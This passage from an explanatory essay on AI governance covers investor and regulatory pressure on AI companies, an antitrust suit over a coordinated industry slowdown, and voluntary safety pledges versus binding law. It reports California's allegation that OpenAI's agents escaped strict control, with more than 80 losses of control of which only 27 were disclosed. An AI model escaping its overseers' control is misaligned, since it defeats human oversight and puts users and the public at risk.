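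It is less clear that investors will punish a company for breaking its promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, which warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. People who buy shares after reading that warning have accepted the risk, although they could still sue if the company misled them. OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". It may expect investors to care about safety, or it may only have wanted to avoid answering to shareholders in the middle of a crisis.

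Regulators have a stronger tool, because a company that breaks a promise may have deceived the people who believed it. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators after disclosing only 27 to the public.

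The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the at least 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty would start at $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change its practices, which could cost more than the penalties. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

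A law against deception penalizes a company when its actions don't match its statements. The company can comply by behaving better or by promising less. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they must follow the frameworks they publish. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing fits this incentive, but the company gave other reasons, and there is no direct evidence that the law influenced it. Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by setting some of the frameworks' content themselves, so that a company can't escape a duty by rewriting its own framework.

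### When customers sue over a slowdown

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit filed on 18 September 2026 by four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, who want to represent all paying users. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

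The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, but they object to the companies doing so together, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces individual responsibility.

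The lawsuit is a problem for the idea that companies can create a shared expectation without a government. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do needs to know what they intend, and public statements are the most obvious way to find out. The plaintiffs treat those statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. If they win, companies will have to slow down alone, which their own senior staff have said is hard, or wait for a law. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

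The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers may advise executives to say less about their rivals. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between rivals, or at least make them possible. In his November essay, he stressed that Anthropic's latest steps were voluntary and unilateral, which is the kind of restraint the plaintiffs say they accept. He had used the same words for an earlier step, so the suit may not be why he stressed this.

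### A step towards law, or a way to put it off

Defenders of voluntary commitments see them as preparation for law. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua calls non-binding rules a "living laboratory" in which governments can test ideas such as risk assessments before making them compulsory. He traces the EU AI Act's transparency and accountability requirements to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. Governments can also revise a guideline in months, while revising a law may take years. The progression from Anthropic's framework to SB 53 supports this view, as does Amodei's November 2026 outline of a federal law, parts of which he said Anthropic had begun to follow voluntarily.

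Japan's approach so far falls between a voluntary promise and an enforceable law. Its 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate with the government's AI policies, and lets the government investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance. The law contains no fines, but an official inquiry could damage a company's reputation. Nobody seems to have measured whether the law has changed what companies do. This would be difficult to measure because an international company that writes a safety report for European regulators will probably publish the same one in Japan. Japan's experience with bicycle helmets suggests that the effect of a duty without a penalty depends heavily on whether someone else supports it. For AI, that might be a ministry or a large company that refuses to buy from developers who ignore the guidance.

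The case against voluntary commitments is that they let a government appear to have acted. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". All but xAI had already signed the first White House commitments in 2023. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the one-page accord recommends internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of the companies' existing practices met parts of the accord.

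The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an external auditor could tell whether a company had complied. But by default the companies choose and pay their auditors, and a company that ignores the accord breaks no law. Its signatories and supporters also disagreed about what it was for. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

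Other federal policies give critics more reason to suspect delay. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary pre-release review of the most advanced models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In March the White House (2026) had proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. If Congress did that and left safety to the accord, promises would replace laws such as SB 53, which grew out of earlier promises. Floridi would call such an accord substitutive. Companies that ask for regulation may also want a version that suits them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

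Both accounts fit part of the record. In California and New York, lawmakers turned company frameworks into legal duties within about two and a half years, while in Washington one set of voluntary promises followed another. The difference seems to lie with the legislators, since largely the same companies made the promises in each case. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which will soon provide another test. A law that made outside audits compulsory would support the view that pledges lead to regulation, while one that cancelled the states' rules and left the audits voluntary would support the critics.
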